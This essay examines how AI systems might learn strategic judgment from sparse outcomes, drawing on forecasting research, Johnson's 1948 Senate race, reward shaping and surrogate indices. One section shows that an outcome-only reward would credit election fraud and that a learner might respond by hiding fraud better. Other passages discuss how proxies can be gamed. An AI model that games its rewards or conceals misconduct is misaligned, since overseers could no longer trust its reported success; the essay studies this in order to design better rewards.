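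Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 how judging skill by results can fail. In their model, which *A normative theory of luck* (2023) explains, success depends on skill and on how strongly early success leads to more success. For example, a song that happens to sell well in its first week gets more airplay and so sells more. Skill varies little between competitors, but the strength of this feedback varies a lot, so the most extreme results come mostly from settings with strong feedback, where a lucky start can outweigh skill. People just below the top have the highest average skill because they are more likely to have succeeded in settings where luck counted for less.

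Liu found the pattern in the American music charts, using data on 8,297 acts from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak at about 40th to 45th place. Acts that peaked between 22nd and 30th did best with their next single. Chart position is an imperfect measure of talent, but the comparison tests success on a second attempt, which matters to anyone deciding whom to imitate.

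Selection also makes the survivors harder to tell apart. If a party promotes only its ablest candidates at each stage, those who reach the final contest will be similarly able, and luck will explain more of the difference in their results. In the 1970s, James March made this argument about careers, using records of Wisconsin school superintendents, whose chances of promotion or dismissal did not appear to vary from person to person. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, shows that even when performance is just skill plus noise, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and then fall as selection becomes stricter.

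Survivorship, the tendency of records to preserve the winners and omit the losers, also makes confounding worse. Of the 525 winners among the 1,000 imaginary campaigns, only 35% used attack advertising. A model trained to imitate them would usually avoid a tactic that helped every campaign that tried it. Adding the losers' records alone would not correct the mistake, since 66% of the losers used the tactic. The model would also need data on which campaigns were behind when they chose it.

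## How do people acquire strategic judgment from the same feedback?

Politicians, generals and founders get the same poor feedback, yet some of them seem to become excellent strategists. If their skill is real and they learned it from experience, then poor feedback doesn't make strategy impossible to learn. But they must have learned from something besides their wins and losses, because so few outcomes carry very little information.

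### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth divided learning environments into kind and wicked ones. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) describes feedback as accurate and reliable in kind environments and absent or biased in wicked ones. A weather forecaster works in a kind environment. Hogarth's best-known wicked example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients he suspected, and each new case seemed to confirm his intuition. A government can make the same mistake if it arms against a harmless neighbour, provokes hostility, and takes that hostility as proof that it was right to arm.

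In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent his career finding errors in professional judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and others who made very good snap decisions. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, which are observable signs with a stable link to what happens next. The person must also have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

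Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that an infant is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests come back positive, because infections have early signs and the nurses have seen many sick infants. Stock-pickers fail the first condition, since a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict its future price.

People can learn good judgment even when luck affects the outcome. Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as highly valid environments because better moves reliably raise the chance of success, even though they often fail. They think long-term political forecasting, like stock-picking, has roughly zero validity. Strategy draws on both kinds of judgment, and Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and unskilled at others. An intelligence analyst may get ample feedback on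 short-term judgments, but feedback on long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Success with the short-term judgments then gives the analyst unearned confidence in the long-term ones.

### How well can people predict politics?

Kahneman and Klein based their pessimism about political forecasting on a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which ran for almost 20 years. Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. In a typical question, as Collins describes in *Expert Political Judgment*, the expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. According to an essay in Cato Unbound, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same.

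Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task was "simply impossible". But Tetlock's study had no public winners or losers, and he had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a tougher test that began in 2011, when the American intelligence research agency IARPA had five research teams compete against one another. Over two years, the teams answered more than 200 questions on topics such as oil prices and clashes in the East China Sea. IARPA scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% therefore scored 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't, and the lowest total won.

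Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won by recruiting thousands of volunteers and experimenting on them. It beat the other teams by 40% and did 60% better than the simple average of its volunteers who worked alone without training. Training people to avoid common errors improved accuracy by about 10%, and so did having them work in teams or prediction markets. The largest gain, 35%, came from a better formula for combining the forecasts, which didn't improve any individual's judgment.

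The training took less than an hour and taught people, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened before. The researchers chose at random who received it, so the comparison avoids the confounding that spoils most records of strategy. The trained group was 6% to 12% more accurate in each of the tournament's four years. The evidence on practice is weaker. Volunteers who updated their forecasts on a question more often were more accurate, but they may have been more motivated. Taking part in an earlier year made no significant difference.

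Each year the project also put its most accurate 2% into elite teams of "superforecasters". Their scores didn't fall back towards the average the next year, as they should have if the forecasters had merely been lucky. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that being on an elite team may itself have helped.

However, these forecasters were predicting events and didn't have to choose a course of action. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the questions generally looked more than a month but less than a year ahead. Skill over longer periods is harder to study because an experiment on ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues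 (2024) avoided this wait by using judgments that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The researchers had deliberately picked subjects that change slowly, but Kahneman and Klein's verdict on long-term political forecasting was still too sweeping.

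### Learning from a sample of one

An airline has to learn what causes crashes from very few of them. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn from so little history and describes two strategies: experiencing a rare event more richly and simulating events that never took place.

Experiencing an event more richly means studying everything that led up to it as well as how it ended. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) recommends treating each accident as a detailed story instead of a single data point. If the only record of Johnson's 1941 Senate race is that he lost, it supplies at most one bit of information. A full account of the campaign could show which counties fell short of expectations, which allies failed to deliver and how the other side responded. Whether an ally kept a promise doesn't depend on who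 won.

Organisations can learn from near misses, which are accidents that almost happened. In hospitals, these are errors that staff catch before any patient is affected. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* notes that they occur more often than harmful events and give warning without harm to patients. Organisations can also learn from imagined failures. In Klein's "premortem", a team about to start a project imagines that the project has already ended in disaster, and each member spends two minutes writing down why.

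These methods are better at producing explanations than at testing them. A near-collision between aircraft is evidence both that flying is dangerous and that the safeguards work. When people imagine how history might have gone differently, their existing beliefs determine what happens, so the exercise can't reveal that those beliefs are wrong. March and colleagues recognised that an organisation needs its members to agree on what an event meant and to be right about it, and they can easily agree without being right. The National Interest's *How America's Generals Can Learn from Their Errors* describes American planners who work hard to avoid repeating the last debacle but neglect the chance that the new plan will fail for different reasons. According to *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, people seldom learn effectively from rare events, although organisations that actively try to learn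 from them can benefit a good deal.

### Borrowed experience and everyday practice

People also learn from other people's results. A senator's young aide watches hundreds of decisions, hears the reasons for them and is corrected the same afternoon by someone who may have learned the lesson by losing an election. *The “Transparency for Safety” Triangle* similarly describes expertise in safety work as growing through supervised practice, shared stories and the study of past accidents. But an apprentice also picks up the mentor's mistakes. History offers far more cases than any mentor could, but they are confounded in the same way as any other record of tactics that people chose for themselves.

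Much of a politician's day also consists of small encounters with quick results. Someone who has 20 conversations a day, 300 days a year, will have had 120,000 after 20 years, and can often see within seconds whether a remark has pleased or offended. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, so a long political career offers enough practice to learn a comparable number. Politicians learn to read people, bargain and judge who will keep a promise, but they get much less practice at deciding which law is worth ten years of bargaining. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, experienced politicians should be better at handling colleagues than at predicting a policy's effects.

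People connect the small results to the distant goal through their beliefs about how the world works. *From T mazes to Labyrinths* (2012) includes this in a mathematical model of learning, in which an action earns credit as soon as it leads to a situation the learner believes is a useful step toward the goal. A value function does the same job in reinforcement learning. A campaign manager who wins an endorsement in spring counts it as a success at once because she believes that endorsements bring votes. If she is wrong, practice will make her better at winning endorsements without helping her win elections.

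Prior knowledge also helps people learn from very few examples. *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example* attributes part of this ability to concepts the learner already has, but quotes other researchers who call the ability a mystery.

### Is the skill real, and does it come from experience?

People become good strategists without thousands of elections to learn from. One conclusion is that sparse and delayed results don't prevent learning in principle, and that AI lacks sample efficiency, the amount a learner improves with each attempt. Superforecasters partly support this, since they show that some people are skilled at judging political events.

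It is less clear that the skill comes from the results. Some people may start out with better judgment and be elected or promoted because of it. Those who do learn have mentors, books and tens of thousands of conversations to learn from, as well as their few wins and losses. The human case therefore shows that a learner can acquire strategic judgment from very few final results if it has plenty of other feedback, but not that anyone can do so from the final results alone.

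Barak and Edelman draw the opposite conclusion, that people overrate strategic skill. They cite Swedish men's scores on cognitive tests for military service, from a study by Dal Bó and others. The scores below are averages for each occupation, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |
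| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Medical doctors | +1.2 | 640 |

The average head of a large firm scored higher on intelligence than about 80% of men, and the average doctor higher than about 88%, yet the heads of large firms earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman infer that societies don't pick their leaders for exceptional intellect. They argue that intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-term strategy because the world is too chaotic for elaborate plans.

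Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the scores show only that IQ stops being a useful measure at that level, where people have strengths in different fields. Kosoy thought it defied common sense to deny that business acumen, charisma and military genius exist. Barak answered that talent exists but has to suit the situation, citing Steve Jobs, who made Apple the largest company in the world but failed with another computer firm, NeXT. Kosoy objected that one could say the same of a mathematician who proves a brilliant theorem and then gets nowhere with a different problem. Leaders also compete against people of similar talent, which hides how much talent matters, and a much larger gap in talent could still produce lopsided results.

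Kosoy's argument about the table is more convincing. The men took these tests for military service, so their scores can't reflect anything they later learned by running a firm. The scores also rise with the size of the firm, which would be unlikely if ability made no difference at the top. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) found that cognitive ability was one of the main predictors of accuracy among the tournament forecasters, along with political knowledge and open-mindedness. Berry and Fowler did not find much effect of chief executives on their firms, which is stronger evidence that people overrate strategists.

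If people do overrate strategic skill, human judgment is an easier standard for AI to beat. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgments with those of simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and worse in only 8, largely because they applied weak cues consistently. But building such a formula requires many similar cases, a measurable result and stable conditions, and political campaigns offer little of any of these.

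The Swedish scores suggest that general reasoning ability is not enough to make a strategist. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, argues that an AI safety researcher's good research record is only weak evidence of good strategic judgment, because the two require different skills. He also argues that people defer too readily to successful researchers on strategy. The same caution applies to an AI system that excels at mathematics.

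Nanda also doubts that anyone can easily identify good strategists in a field where nobody finds out who was right. One respondent suggested looking for people who had gained influence over policy, or who had spotted an important problem years before others did. Nanda replied that gaining political influence seemed a very different skill, and that spotting problems early was a special case of having a good forecasting record.

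Such a record may not settle arguments about the distant future. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had superforecasters and subject specialists discuss threats to humanity's survival for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much. A developer who wanted expert strategists to judge an AI system's plans would first have to decide which experts to believe.

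## Which parts of strategy can be checked before the final result?

Developers can check parts of a plan even when they can't decide which experts to believe about the whole. A campaign plan contains claims about election law, estimates of how people will vote and forecasts of what rivals will do, and many of these prove right or wrong months before the election result. If developers can score enough of these parts, it matters less that final results are late and few.

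Strategic work has roughly nine parts. A strategist establishes the facts and the rules, estimates where other people stand, predicts how they will respond, thinks of options, chooses among them, decides when to act, carries out the plan, and notices when it is failing and changes it. Somebody also has to choose the goal. The table shows ratings of how well a trainer could check each part in a US Senate campaign. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and would differ for a war or a company.

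| Part of the work | How soon | How often | By whom | Shows what would have happened otherwise? | How easy to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and rules | Minutes to days | Hundreds of times | Anyone with the records | Not needed | Hard |
| Where others stand | Days to weeks | Dozens of times | Pollsters | Not needed | Fairly hard |
| How others will respond | Days to months | Dozens of times | Anyone with a dated forecast | Only for the action taken | Fairly easy |
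| Generating options | At once for feasibility, never for completeness | At every decision | Specialists | No | Easy |
| Choosing among options | Weeks if the campaign can try both, otherwise never | Rarely | Experimenters | Only if someone tries the alternative | Hard in a random test, otherwise easy |
| Timing | At once for deadlines, otherwise rarely | A few times | Election officials | Rarely | Fairly easy |
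| Carrying out the plan | The same day | Hundreds of times | Staff and observers | Not needed | Easy |
| Noticing failure and changing course | Days to weeks | Several times | Anyone with dated notes | No | Fairly easy |
| Choosing the goal | Never, from results alone | Once or twice | The people it affects, by argument | No | Easy |

### Facts, positions and forecasts

A campaign raises hundreds of questions about facts and rules, such as when nominations close or who certifies the result. The answers are on record, and anyone can look them up in minutes, or in a few days if a clerk has to find a document. They are the same whatever the campaign does, so a trainer can check the model's answers without knowing what would have happened if the campaign had acted differently. Cheating is hard because the record exists before the model answers.

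Estimates of where people stand take longer to check. A poll takes days, and a legislator's position may stay hidden until a vote weeks later. Polls also cost money, so a campaign can check dozens of estimates rather than hundreds. Again, the trainer doesn't need to compare one course of action with another. Voters sometimes tell a campaign what it wants to hear, and a campaign can poll only its supporters, but using an outside pollster makes it fairly hard to skew the results in these ways.

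To score a forecast of how others will respond, a trainer needs a dated record of it and can then apply the squared-error rule that IARPA used in its forecasting tournament. A political campaign raises dozens of questions to forecast. Some are answered within days, such as whether a rival replies to an attack, and others take months. A forecaster can game the score by picking safe questions or wording a forecast vaguely, so the trainer should set the questions. A more serious limit is that the trainer can score only forecasts about the action taken. If the candidate attacks, nobody finds out how the rival would have responded to silence.

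### Options, choices and timing

Specialists can immediately check whether an option is legal and affordable at every decision. They can't tell whether a list of options is complete, because the record doesn't include options nobody thought of. Checking feasibility also doesn't show what an option would have achieved, so a model rewarded for the number of feasible options could easily produce many useless ones.

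Costs aside, choosing option A over option B is right if:

P(win | A) > P(win | B)

A campaign that picks option A over option B sees only the result of A, so it can't tell from that result which option was better. For some choices, a campaign can try both options. It can send one leaflet to a random half of a county and a different leaflet to the other half, then compare the responses within weeks. Random assignment also makes the test hard to manipulate. But a campaign can't try both options for its biggest choices, such as whether to run at all, so a winner can always cite the win as proof of good judgment on those choices.

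Journalists judged George H. W. Bush's 1988 campaign by its result, after he came from behind in the polls to beat Michael Dukakis. *Party Competition and Media Messages* objects that knowledgeable academics had expected Bush to win before the campaign began, and that the same campaign could easily have looked desperate if he had lost.

Good timing is hard to check because a campaign can't make the same decision at two different times and compare the results. An election official can say immediately that a candidate filed too late, but nobody can say whether announcing in March would have worked better than announcing in May. A campaign can test smaller questions of timing, such as when to send a letter, by randomly varying the date between towns, but it makes only a few large timing decisions. A model scored only on whether it meets deadlines could do well by doing everything early.

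### Execution, correction and the goal

Staff and observers can check the same day whether the candidate reached the towns on the schedule and kept to the message. A campaign provides hundreds of these checks, and they need no comparison because they only measure whether people did what the plan required. But they are easy to game. A campaign that counts speeches, for example, will get short speeches to small crowds. Passing the checks also doesn't show that the plan was good, since a team can carry out a bad plan perfectly.

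A warning that the plan is failing is a kind of forecast. If the warning is dated, trainers can compare it with polls or returns days or weeks later, perhaps several times in a campaign. They must also count false alarms, because a model that warns every day will catch every failure. The change of course that follows is harder to judge, because once the campaign drops the old plan, nobody learns whether it would have recovered.

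Results can show whether a candidate reached a goal, but not whether it was worth reaching. Two people could agree about every consequence of a senator's career and still disagree about whether it was good for the country. The people affected can only argue about that. A campaign also sets its main goal only once or twice. Some goals can be partly checked because they are a means to something else. For example, a candidate who wants office in order to build dams can find out whether senators get dams built. But a model free to choose its own goal could always score well by choosing an easy one.

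Description and execution are therefore largely checkable, but prediction is checkable only in part. A choice depends on forecasts for every option, and only the forecasts for the chosen option can be compared with what happened. If campaigns nearly always attack when they are behind and stay quiet when they are ahead, a model could forecast all of their results accurately while its forecasts about staying quiet when behind remained largely untested.

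### Johnson's campaign in Texas, 1948

Patel writes in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that, if the AI companies' bet is right, an AI placed in Texas politics in 1948 could give better advice than Lyndon Johnson about winning the Senate seat. That race is unusually well documented. The LBJ Library's *1948 Chronology* (2025) follows Johnson almost day by day.

Texas was then a one-party state, so the Democratic nominee was nearly certain to become senator. Johnson, a congressman, ran against Coke Stevenson, a popular former governor, and George Peddy, a lawyer. Nobody won a majority in the first round on 24 July, so Johnson and Stevenson went to a run-off on 28 August.

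A trainer could have scored the campaign's execution every day. Four days after opening his campaign, Johnson went into hospital with a kidney stone and missed a rally. He didn't get back to Texas until 4 June. From 15 June he toured by helicopter, a machine most Texans had never seen, and by 17 July he had given 348 speeches. Staff reported how audiences reacted. In Jacksonville, Johnson interviewed an imaginary Stevenson, answering for him in a low voice with a corncob pipe in his mouth, and an aide reported that crowds liked it.

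Johnson's crowds were a poor guide to votes, because people who came to see his helicopter weren't a random sample of voters. In early July the crowds were chanting that there would be no run-off, and on 17 July Johnson was confident of leading the first round. A week later he finished 71,460 votes behind Stevenson.

Other forecasts took several weeks to check. In early April Claude Wild, who later managed the campaign, doubted that the sitting senator, W. Lee O'Daniel, would run again, and O'Daniel withdrew on 20 May. Published polls put Stevenson ahead of Johnson by 64% to 28% on 16 May and by 47% to 37% on 20 June. A value function that credited Johnson's decisions with narrowing the gap could easily have rewarded the wrong ones. Johnson was ill for ten of the days between the polls, and the helicopter had been flying for less than a week by the second. O'Daniel's withdrawal and the publicity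 from Johnson's own announcement may each have helped him.

The first round was the best early check, because it gave a result for every county five weeks before the run-off. Emma Webb, a Johnson supporter in Elgin who helped run a polling station, was surprised to find that many Black voters there had never heard of him. By 5 August she was arranging to speak at their church. Johnson had lost the county around San Antonio by two to one in the first round, but he went back several times in August, won over nearly all of its important leaders, and carried it in the run-off. He also opened the run-off campaign in Peddy's home county, at a rally that Peddy's friends had arranged.

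By election night a trainer could have seen gains in the places where Johnson had worked hardest. He carried Peddy's counties in East Texas, although Stevenson took the Peddy vote around Houston. It was much less clear how individual voters had moved. In 1994 Dale Baum and James Hailey estimated that Stevenson won about half of Peddy's voters and Johnson a fifth. But about 113,000 people who had voted for Stevenson in July stayed home in August, compared with 4,000 of Johnson's.

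Even the winner was unknown on election night. The LBJ Library records how the lead moved as counties sent in and revised their returns:

| Date | Leader | Lead in votes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August | Johnson | 693 |
| 30 August | Stevenson | 119 |
| 31 August | Stevenson | 349 |
| 1 September | Stevenson | 362 |
| 2 September | Stevenson | 255 |
| 3 September | Johnson | 17 |
| 4 September | Johnson | 162 |
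| 13 September | Johnson | 87 |

On 1 September the Texas Election Bureau said it had complete returns from every county. A program that computed the reward that day would have scored the campaign 0, but two days later it would have scored it 1.

Nobody will ever be able to score some of Johnson's choices. After the first round he thought of dropping out, but his advisers talked him out of it. His decision to stay in is easier to judge than most, since a candidate who withdraws can't win, and other people were already running for his House seat. The decision to campaign by helicopter is harder to judge. On 23 June strong winds forced Johnson to visit seven towns by car. Because the wind had nothing to do with politics, those towns make a fair comparison with the ones he reached by air, but seven is far too few to show whether the helicopter helped.

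Johnson could have tested the helicopter's effect by choosing at random which of the state's 254 counties to visit by air and which by car. If county results otherwise varied by about 8 points, 127 counties in each group would probably have been enough to detect an effect of 3 points. He could not have tested his decision to run in this way, or his decision to build the run-off campaign around Stevenson's refusal to take a position on labour law.

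### What would a win-or-lose reward have taught?

The late ballots that put Johnson ahead on 3 September came from Jim Wells County, in South Texas. Accounts differ slightly on how they split between the two candidates, but without them Stevenson would have won by between 111 and 114 votes.

The evidence of fraud is strong. At a federal hearing on 22 September, witnesses described a change of ink on the precinct's polling list where the late names began, and four people on the list said they hadn't voted. In 1977 Luis Salas, the precinct's election judge, told the Associated Press that he had watched two men add about 200 names in alphabetical order and had certified them on the orders of George Parr, the local political boss (Mangan, 1977). The LBJ Presidential Library (2023) has since released recordings of the interviews.

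Salas's word alone would be weak evidence, because he had testified in 1948 that the count was proper, but his later account fits the list. His claim that Johnson asked for the votes in person has less support. Everyone else he placed at that meeting had died by 1977, and Johnson had denied buying votes.

No court determined the honest count. *LBJ v. Coke Stevenson* (Daniel, 2012) describes how Johnson's lawyers obtained an order at 9:50 on a Friday night to prevent a recount in Jim Wells County. The party's executive committee then approved Johnson's nomination by 29 votes to 28. When a federal judge sent investigators to examine the disputed ballots, the lawyers asked an appeals court for a stay, expecting a refusal that would let them go straight to Justice Hugo Black of the Supreme Court. Black halted the investigation three days before the deadline for issuing the November ballot. Johnson's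 defenders say that Stevenson's side cheated as much elsewhere, but no court tested those votes.

If a trainer used REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.5 and scored the official result as R = 1, the speeches, the visits to San Antonio, the names added late and the order that prevented a recount would each get a credit of 0.5. If nobody had added the names, R would have been 0, and the same speeches and visits would each have got −0.5.

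More accurate credit assignment would make this worse. If the trainer could replay the count a thousand times, sometimes with the late names and sometimes without, Johnson would win far more often with them, while one more speech in July would hardly matter. The trainer would correctly conclude that the fraud was one of the campaign's most valuable actions. More data wouldn't help either, because the error is in what the trainer chose to reward.

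The trainer could subtract a penalty for fraud, but only when somebody detects it. Suppose fraud raises the chance of winning from 10% to 90%, officials discover it 20% of the time, and discovery costs the candidate both the win and a penalty L. If a win is worth 1, honesty pays better only when:

0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × L < 0.1

The penalty must then exceed 3.1 times the value of a win. A learner might also respond by hiding the fraud better. Salas told Mangan that he had warned Parr not to add the names alphabetically and had suggested mixing up the letters. If that cut the risk of discovery to 5%, the penalty would have to exceed 15.1 times the value of a win.

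It would have worked better here to score the rules on who may vote separately from their execution, which includes whether a polling list contains only people who voted. On 10 September, less than two weeks after the run-off, Stevenson went to Jim Wells County and challenged the precinct's return. In an afternoon, an independent inspector with free access to the list could have noticed the ink and the alphabetical order, neither of which was visible in the official total.

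Lyndon Johnson learned from a single election result, though few trainers would want an AI to learn the same lesson. The Story of Texas' *Lyndon Johnson Senate Campaign Flyer, 1941* explains that his campaign manager asked officials for final totals early in the evening of the 1941 election. This let the team of his opponent, O'Daniel, know how many votes it needed, and O'Daniel won with late, fraudulent returns. According to the biographer Robert Dallek, Johnson arranged in 1948 for allies who controlled votes to hold back their totals until the statewide count was in.

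### Quick experiments on voters

Campaigns can test messages much faster than whole strategies, because each voter is a separate trial. In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent letters to randomly chosen households before a primary in Michigan. Turnout was 29.7% among people who got no letter, 31.5% among those whose letter urged them to do their civic duty, and 37.8% among those whose letter listed whether they and their neighbours had voted in the past and promised an updated list after the election.

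The formula used earlier for rallies shows that detecting the civic-duty letter's 1.8-point effect takes about 10,300 people in each group, while detecting the neighbours letter's 8.1-point effect takes about 530. The true numbers are a little higher because people in the same house got the same letter. One county can supply that many voters in a single election.

Changing people's votes is harder than getting them to vote. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate.

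Small effects can still decide a close race. If the civic-duty letter had worked as well in Texas in 1948, sending it to all 477,077 of Stevenson's July voters would have brought roughly 8,600 more of them to the run-off, about a hundred times Johnson's margin.

A trainer who rewarded turnout would prefer the letter about the neighbours, which raised turnout more than four times as much. But the experiment measured only whether people voted, and a candidate who signed such a letter might bring out voters for the other side.

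## When can an early signal stand in for the final result?

A trainer who rewarded a campaign for turnout would be using a proxy, an intermediate signal that replaces the final result as the training target. Two bodies of theory explain when this is safe. Reward shaping, from reinforcement learning, adds an early signal to the final result to speed up learning. The surrogate index, from statistics, uses early signals to predict a final result that hasn't arrived yet.

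### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the mistake with a simpler bicycle problem, in which the program loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 at the goal. If it also gets a bonus of 3 points for each step towards the goal, it gains 2 points for a step forward and still loses only 1 for a step back. Each step forward and back therefore gains it 1 point, and a program that rides back and forth for long enough scores more than one that reaches the goal.

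Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a bonus avoids this problem if it has the following form:

bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Φ, the potential, gives each state a number, such as its closeness to the goal, and γ is the discount per step. If Φ rises by 3 with each step towards the goal and there is no discount, a step forward earns 3 extra points and a step back loses them again. Over T steps, the bonuses add up to:

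[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as do all the other intermediate terms. If the trainer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends only on where the attempt began, so it changes the total reward for every way of behaving by the same amount, and the best one is still the best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) limits this guarantee to bonuses added to the task's own reward, which excludes signals that replace that reward.

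Suppose the potential is a campaign's chance of winning as estimated from polls, with no discount. It starts at 0.40, rises to 0.55 after a debate and falls to 0.50 on the eve of the vote, so the first two bonuses are +0.15 and −0.05. After the vote the potential drops to zero, which adds a bonus of −0.50 and brings the total to −0.40. Now suppose the campaign buys advertising that raises the estimate to 0.90 on the eve of the vote but wins no votes. The campaign gains an extra 0.40 that day and loses it the next, so the total is still −0.40.

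The campaign loses the bonus only when the vote arrives. If a trainer ended each attempt just before the vote to avoid the wait, the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) includes in the total for any attempt of finite length, would not be zero. The campaign with the extra advertising would score 0.50 and the other 0.10, so the trainer would be rewarding poll results instead of votes.

Shaping can therefore speed up learning from final results but can't replace them. It helps only methods that give credit to individual steps, so it makes no difference to the method that Song and colleagues used on bug reports. All the attempts at one bug start from the same state, so the bonuses change their total rewards by the same amount, which the method removes when it subtracts the average.

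How much reward shaping helps depends on the potential. The ideal potential is a value function that assumes every later decision is the best possible. It gives the best action in any state an average immediate reward of exactly zero, and a worse action a negative average equal to the expected reward lost by choosing it, so the learner wouldn't need to look ahead. But a trainer who had this function would already know what each decision was worth, and the purpose of the training was to learn that.

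Klassen suggests approximating it. Ng and colleagues worked with a program crossing a grid, where moves succeeded about 80% of the time, and estimated the number of steps left by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8. They knew the map and the odds that a move would succeed, but nobody has a similar formula for how far a candidate is from winning a Senate seat.

### Predicting a result that hasn't arrived

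Economists often need to know whether a programme works years before its final results are in. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two incomplete sets of data. One is an experiment with early measures but no long-term results. The other is a set of records with both early measures and long-term results, but no information about who took part in a programme. The researchers use the records to predict the long-term result from the early measures:

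index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, records]

Y is the long-term result, S is the set of early measures, and X is each person's background before the programme. The index is then calculated for everyone in the experiment. The estimated effect is the average index for people in the programme minus the average for people outside it.

The method needs three assumptions. In the table, W shows whether a person was in the programme, P shows which dataset the person belongs to (E is the experiment), and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". Y(1) and Y(0) are the results the person would have with and without the programme, and S(1) and S(0) are the corresponding values of S.

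| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)), given X and P = E | Among people with the same background, entry to the programme is as good as random |
| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y, given S, X and P = E | For people with the same early measures and background, being in the programme makes no further difference to the prediction |
| Comparability | P ⊥ Y, given S and X | The same early measures and background predict the same results in both sets of data |

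Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian job programme for people on welfare. In Riverside, an experiment in the late 1980s had assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers followed them for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them from the first six quarters, using records of 13,725 people in three other places.

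| Effect of the programme | First six quarters alone | Surrogate index from six quarters | Actual, over nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | +11.7 points | +6.1 points | +6.4 points |
| Earnings per quarter | +$327 | +$239 | +$249 |

The early gains faded, so treating them as permanent would have nearly doubled the estimated effect on employment. The index accounted for the fading because the records showed how strongly early employment predicted later employment. Its estimate also had a smaller standard error than the nine-year experiment's, because it excluded later chance events unrelated to the programme.

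The index needed more than one quarter of early data, though. With only one quarter, it predicted a gain of 1.1 points. Surrogacy clearly failed, because people in the programme later did about 5 points better than others with the same first-quarter record. With six quarters of data, that difference almost disappeared. Comparability still failed a statistical test, even though the estimate was close to the actual result.

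Athey and colleagues could check all this only because they had the nine-year results. The two incomplete datasets can't show whether the assumptions hold. Without assuming surrogacy, the six quarters of data were consistent with any effect on employment from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

### A surrogate that failed

In the 1980s, doctors had good reason to suppress extra heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that such beats can develop into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping properly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats well.

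The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also save lives. It randomly gave patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress either the drugs or a placebo. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). Company records on more than 3,000 earlier patients had not shown the danger, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1990).

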